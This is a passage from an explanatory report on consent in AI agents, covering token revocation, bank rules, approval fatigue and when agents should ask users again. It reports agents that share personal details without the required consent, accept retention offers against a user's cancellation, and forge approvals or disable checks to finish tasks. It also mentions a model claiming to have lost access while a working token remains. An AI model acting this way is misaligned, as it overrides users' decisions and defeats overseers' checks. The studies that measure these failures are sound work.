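Outside recipients are the hardest to reach. In the restaurant example from Jenkins and colleagues, the first provider still has the user's address after the booking fails. Suppose the agent gets a table at a second restaurant and the user then calls off the dinner. The agent will contact the second restaurant to cancel the reservation, but a program that works through a list of bookings will skip the first restaurant because there is no booking to cancel.

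If the agent keeps a list of its disclosures, including those made for failed bookings, it can tell both restaurants that the user no longer consents to their keeping the address. Proximus similarly had to tell other companies that a customer had withdrawn consent.

Even a good list of recipients may include only those the agent contacted directly. If the restaurant gave the address to a delivery company, the restaurant has the record of that. Jenkins and colleagues warn that another organisation may control the logs an overseer needs, and call for research into who has the duty to intervene or put things right at each point in such a chain. For now, the agent can ask the restaurant to pass on the withdrawal, and should tell the user which recipients have confirmed and which haven't replied.

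### What revoking a token does

Many services give agents access through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use a digital pass, called a token, in place of the user's password. According to Muruaga, this kind of mechanism determines, when the token is issued, whether an application may act for a user. Ending that permission later takes a separate step.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how an application can tell the service that issued a token to cancel it. The application usually has an access token, which it sends with each request, and a longer-lasting refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. If the application revokes the refresh token, the service should also cancel the access tokens based on the same grant, provided it can.

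Not every service can do that immediately. Some websites accept an access token after checking only its signature and expiry time, without contacting the issuer. Suppose the agent gets a one-hour token at 2:30 and Ana revokes its access at 3:00. A hotel website that works this way would accept the token until 3:30. Shorter-lived tokens reduce this delay, and a website can remove most of it by checking the token with the issuer at every request.

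Revoking a token also removes all the access it grants, while people often want to withdraw only part of it. If one token lets the agent manage all of Ana's bookings, revoking it stops the agent's work on her flight as well as her hotel. It can even prevent the agent from carrying out her withdrawal, because the agent needs access to cancel the room. It is better to block new bookings, let the agent cancel the room, and then revoke the token. That requires either a narrower token or an intermediary that holds the credentials and decides which requests to make with them. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that use such an intermediary, which also means the agent never has a reusable credential to lose.

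The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, finalised in 2025, lets one service send signed notices of such changes to others that have subscribed, for example when a login session ends or someone changes a password. The hotel website could then reject the agent's session at 3:01 without waiting for the token to expire.

Only subscribers get these notices, and each decides how to respond. The standard events concern accounts, sessions, credentials and devices, and none of them means that Luis no longer agrees to car hire. Signals and revoked tokens block further access, but they don't delete copies, refund deposits or recall emails. The agent has to deal separately with data already shared and actions already taken.

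### Proving that access has ended

A customer may one day have to prove that they withdrew an agent's access. The American bank Wells Fargo changed its online banking terms on 24 November 2026. According to its summary of the changes, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The customer is responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank may restrict or block certain tools.

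The agreement requires customers to keep proof of revocation, which the summary doesn't mention. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the agreement's new section 15, which makes customers responsible for "properly and timely revoking any authorization" they have given an agent. They must also keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reports the same duties and adds that customers remain responsible until they have notified the bank.

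The bank's reason for this, a spokesperson told American Banker in a report Colliander summarises, is that customers can give and withdraw an agent's access outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see it happen. This is the problem of apparent authority again. If Ana cancels her agent's permission in the agent's own app, her bank still sees a familiar program with a working login.

But the arrangement puts much of the burden on the person least able to inspect the software. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer does everything right and can prove they told the agent to stop, but it carries on. Under the terms as reported, that proof wouldn't be enough unless the customer had also notified the bank.

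The law may limit the losses the bank can pass on to the customer. Under Regulation E, the US rules on electronic transfers, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days generally loses no more than $50. But according to Colliander, if the customer gave someone access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the customer tells the bank that the person's authority has ended. No court or regulator has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. Faisal notes that the bank's terms exclude business accounts from these liability rules.

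Ana should therefore revoke the agent's access where she granted it, tell the bank separately and keep the bank's reply. The agent's provider can give her a receipt that shows what she withdrew, when the provider received her request, which tokens it revoked and which payments were still in progress. The system that controls access should issue the receipt, not the model, because the model may write "I no longer have access to your account" while a working token is still in its settings.

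## When should an agent ask again?

Ana explicitly cancelled the hotel, so the agent didn't need to ask whether she still wanted it. She hasn't withdrawn her other approvals, but they are getting old. It is now five o'clock, and she last mentioned the flights at nine this morning. Her silence could mean that she is content, busy or having doubts.

The agent can ask Ana whether a permission still holds. If it asks too rarely, it will eventually rely on one that doesn't, but if it asks before every step, she will start tapping "yes" without reading, and her answers will no longer show what she agrees to.

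### How attention wears off

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue" and reports that users of the coding agent accept 93% of its permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

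Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers risked little because they weren't working on their own projects. The fall over a session is harder to dismiss, although the people who reach 50 prompts may also be those who click fastest.

Some software practitioners say they have the same habit. In the survey from *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Only 47.7% believed they read requests carefully.

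Some people avoid being asked by having the agent's actions approved automatically. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic data in which new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reports, and in 31 of the 290 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear.

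An automated check can do some of this work. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. But those commands were dangerous no matter who asked for them, and consent is harder to judge. In a separate test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated an earlier approval as covering the action. Such a check could spare Ana many questions, but it can't find out whether Luis still agrees.

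### Asking the right questions

An agent that asks Ana too many questions will try her patience. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested whether agents have to ask a lot to respect a user's limits. The benchmark has agents book flights, restaurant tables, doctor's appointments and other things for a scripted user on a scripted platform. The user names two personal details that the agent must ask about before sharing and, in some tasks, a price above which the agent needs approval.

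The benchmark specifies which questions each task requires, so it counts necessary and unnecessary questions separately. To succeed, an agent has to make the right booking, share only what the service needs, get every required consent, stay within its spending authority and report truthfully.

A simple rule-based program that asks exactly the required questions succeeds in every task. One that asks before every step also succeeds in every task, but it asks 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. One that never asks succeeds in 51% of tasks.

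Liu then tested 17 open-weight models, whose success rates ranged from 2% to 82%. The more faithful models tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions (a correlation of −0.67). Gemma-4-31B, the best of them, asked 82% of the required questions and only 0.03 unnecessary ones per task. GLM-4.7-Flash asked 2.44 unnecessary questions per task, yet missed a third of the required ones and succeeded in 33% of tasks. Excluding two very small models that kept repeating themselves weakens the correlation slightly, to −0.61.

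The most common breach was sending a detail without checking with the user, who had asked to be consulted about it first. The models did this in 22% of the standard tasks. The service nearly always needed that detail, so the scripted user would have agreed. A real user might have refused, and the models could only have found out by asking.

Telling the models to ask more didn't fix this. Liu told two of them to ask when unsure, and their success rose by three and four points, which could be chance. Telling them not to bother the user lowered it by four points in both.

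In two variants of the benchmark, the user writes to the agent during the task. In the update variant, the user adds a requirement after the agent's first action. For example, a user who asked for a nonstop flight might now also want a refundable fare. Success was 10 points higher than in the standard tasks, which seems to suggest that agents handle changes well.

The results of the reminder variant show why that conclusion would be wrong. The user writes at the same moment but only restates the original requirement, and success rose by only two points, which could again be chance. Liu attributes the rest of the gain to the list of options, where the new requirement left one suitable choice and ruled out a tempting, more expensive one. The update also raised the number of unnecessary questions from 0.62 to 0.87 per task.

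The scripted user always answers correctly and never gets tired, so the benchmark can count interruptions but can't measure fatigue. It also leaves out the strongest commercial models and runs most of the others without extended reasoning. Still, its main finding fits with AuthorizationBench, where Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user. Designers should therefore focus more on which questions the agent asks than on how many.

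### A simple rule for asking

As an illustration, suppose an agent asks whenever

*p* × *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the permission has lapsed, *H* is the harm of acting wrongly, and *c* is the cost of interrupting. Suppose interrupting Ana costs her $1 worth of attention, and the agent estimates a 5% chance that she no longer wants something she approved this morning.

| | Adding the flight times to her calendar | Buying a non-refundable ticket |
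|---|---|---|
| Harm if the permission has lapsed | $2, for the trouble of deleting the entry | $380 |
| 5% of that harm | $0.10 | $19 |
| Cost of asking | $1 | $1 |
| What the agent does | Adds the entry and mentions it in its next report | Asks |
| Asking is worthwhile if *p* is above | 50% | About 0.3% |

The numbers are invented, and a real agent would have to guess them too. For the ticket, the guess hardly matters, because almost any real doubt justifies asking. The rule is least reliable in intermediate cases, such as a $30 booking that Ana could cancel for a fee.

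The rule simplifies the value of information, an older idea from decision theory that *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models. The paper's agent compares the best decision it could make now with the best it could make after hearing the answer, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

Their version also covers cases where the agent would otherwise hold back. Let *B* be what Ana gains from the ticket if she still wants it. For a single yes-or-no question with a truthful answer, the value of asking is

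the smaller of *p* × *H* and (1 − *p*) × *B*

If Ana has almost certainly changed her mind, *p* is close to 1 and the second term is tiny. The agent then gains little by asking, so it should simply not buy the ticket.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But their agents were trying to find out what a user wanted, not whether an earlier permission still held.

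Both versions assume that Ana reads the question. Suppose she notices a lapsed permission only as often as Anthropic's testers noticed a dangerous command, which was 17% of the time early in the day and 5% after 50 prompts. The $19 question about the ticket is then worth $3.23 early in the day and $0.95 after 50 prompts, which is less than the cost of asking. She would surely recognise her own change of mind more often than that, but every needless question about a calendar entry still makes the later question about the ticket less useful. The agent should still ask before buying the ticket, and it should skip needless questions to save her attention for that one.

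### What the rule must not decide

Some people will object to the whole calculation. Luis may refuse to give a car-hire company his passport number for a bad reason or no reason, and his right to refuse means little if an agent can weigh it against Ana's wish for a quiet afternoon.

The rule applies only while the agent is uncertain whether a permission still holds. Once Luis has said no, the agent has nothing left to estimate, and no amount of time saved can outweigh his answer. The rule also can't create a permission that nobody gave. A user who says "ask me before sharing my phone number" hasn't yet allowed the agent to share it, so the agent isn't justified in skipping the question just because the user would probably have agreed.

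Models don't always respect a known decision. In a separate set of Liu's tasks, the user asked the agent to cancel a subscription, and the platform offered a discount or a one-month pause instead. The agent accepted an offer in 168 of 1,343 runs when the user hadn't ruled out such offers beforehand, and in none when the user had. Three models accounted for nearly all of the 168. The user had asked to cancel in every run, so their decision was clear even when they hadn't ruled out offers.

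The reply is convincing only if the agent is honest about its uncertainty. An agent that never reads new messages could always claim it saw no reason for doubt, so an agent should check whatever it can without disturbing anyone before it estimates *p*.

The agent should also consider who could be harmed and who is spared the interruption. If it skips a question to Luis because Ana is in a hurry, Luis bears the risk so that Ana saves time. The agent should judge the harm as Luis would see it, and weigh it only against the time the question would take him.

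Even then, the rule accepts that the agent will occasionally do something a person no longer wants. That seems tolerable for a calendar entry, as it would be with a human assistant. It seems much less tolerable for sharing personal data, which nobody can reliably take back. Designers would do better to have the agent ask again whenever there is real doubt about a disclosure, without trying to quantify the harm.

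### Ways to ask less

An agent can often resolve its doubt with a smaller question, or with none.

| Method | In Ana's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the status silently | Read new messages and reload the fare before paying | It can't reveal a change of mind that nobody has recorded |
| Ask only about what changed | "The fare is now $430. The dates and passengers are the same." | The change may make her doubt the whole trip |
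| Group questions | Ask about the fare, the bag and the seats in one message | One "yes" may cover something she didn't notice |
| Set an expiry in advance | "You can book until eight tonight" | She may change her mind at seven |

The agent should try the silent lookup first, since Ana doesn't have to do anything. *EnvOS* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on ten tasks in which a record changed without notice. The agent passed all ten when its final review step showed the record again and failed all ten when it didn't. A harness can therefore show the model the current facts at the right moment, rather than relying on the model to look them up.

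To ask only about what changed, the agent has to know which permissions the change affects. Selective invalidation is meant to identify them. The question should still include the original limit, because Ana may not remember that she said $400 when she reads "Approve $430?" In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved far fewer forbidden requests when they could see their earlier instructions and the combined effect of the action.

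Grouping questions may also lead people to pay more attention to each one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% rejection rate shows that users aren't approving plans by reflex, but the gap doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) offers some guidance on how large the groups should be. Its model places checks at intervals during a task, balancing the time people spend checking an agent's work against the time they lose by finding a mistake late and redoing the steps after it. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The model suits mistakes that people can fix by redoing steps. An agent needs to ask separately before paying for a non-refundable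 ticket, regardless of when the next check is scheduled.

An agent also has to group questions by who decides them. The message to Ana can ask about the fare and the bag, but the question about Luis's insurance has to go to Luis.

Decisions made in advance are less reliable than they sound. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Some participants approved or refused each action. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things.

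The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on everything. Perhaps they relaxed because they had already set rules. Yan can't show why, and didn't assign all of the rule-setters at random. Still, the result suggests that people don't automatically answer more carefully when they see fewer prompts. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated fatigue and similarly found that cutting prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

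A permission with an expiry date ends by itself unless Ana renews it. A tight boundary can limit the permission's scope in a similar way. ConLeash in *Options, Not Clicks*, for example, reuses an approval only within limits the user has chosen. For Ana's trip, it often works better to end a permission at an event than at a set time. "Until the flights are booked" ends it when she no longer needs it, whereas "until eight" may interrupt her in the middle of a booking.

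### When nobody answers

Suppose the agent asks Ana at 4:50 whether it may pay $430, and she doesn't reply. It still has permission to spend only $400. Silence isn't consent, and writing "I'll buy it at six unless you object" doesn't make it consent unless Ana agreed to that arrangement beforehand.

The hotel was different, because Ana had already told the agent to cancel it.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that denies an unanswered request after a fixed time and records that no person decided. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) adds that the harness should tell the model that nobody refused. Otherwise, the agent might record that Luis rejected the insurance when he was only asleep, and never offer it to him again. A refusal can be ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users show whether they are rejecting one action or the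 whole approach, so that the agent doesn't respond to "no" with a slightly different version of the same purchase.

In the design from *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent learns that its request is pending and can carry on with other tasks or plan an alternative while it waits. Ana's agent could look for flights under $400 or place a free hold on this one. When it asks her, it should also tell her what it will do if she doesn't answer, for example, "If I don't hear from you by six, I'll let this fare go and keep looking." One reminder before the deadline is reasonable, but a reminder every ten minutes would bring back the fatigue.

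An agent told to finish a task may break a rule rather than wait for approval. Lee and colleagues gave agents three tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, a software release needed an approval that the release manager hadn't issued, so the agent could finish only by forging the approval or disabling the check. With no user present, three open-weight models broke a rule in 38.9% of runs. When the harness also included an instruction not to leave the task unfinished, the rate rose to 68.8%.

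The rate was 53.7% with simulated users who stayed silent, replied "Okay, continue" or said they trusted the agent, and 41.7% with one who kept asking the agent for its reasons. These tasks were deliberately impossible, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. But a designer who wants an agent to wait for an answer has to let it stop with the job unfinished. Claude Code's harness, for example, ends the process if its automated check keeps blocking the agent and there is no person to ask.

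An agent may also need to ask again when an approval arrives late. *Agent-First Tool API* stores the exact action and resumes it after approval, so the details can't change during the wait. But circumstances may have changed, so *Faramesh* (2026) evaluates the action again after a person approves it and before running it. If Ana finally approves the $430 fare at 5:55 and it has risen to $455, her approval doesn't cover the extra $25, and the agent has to ask her about it.
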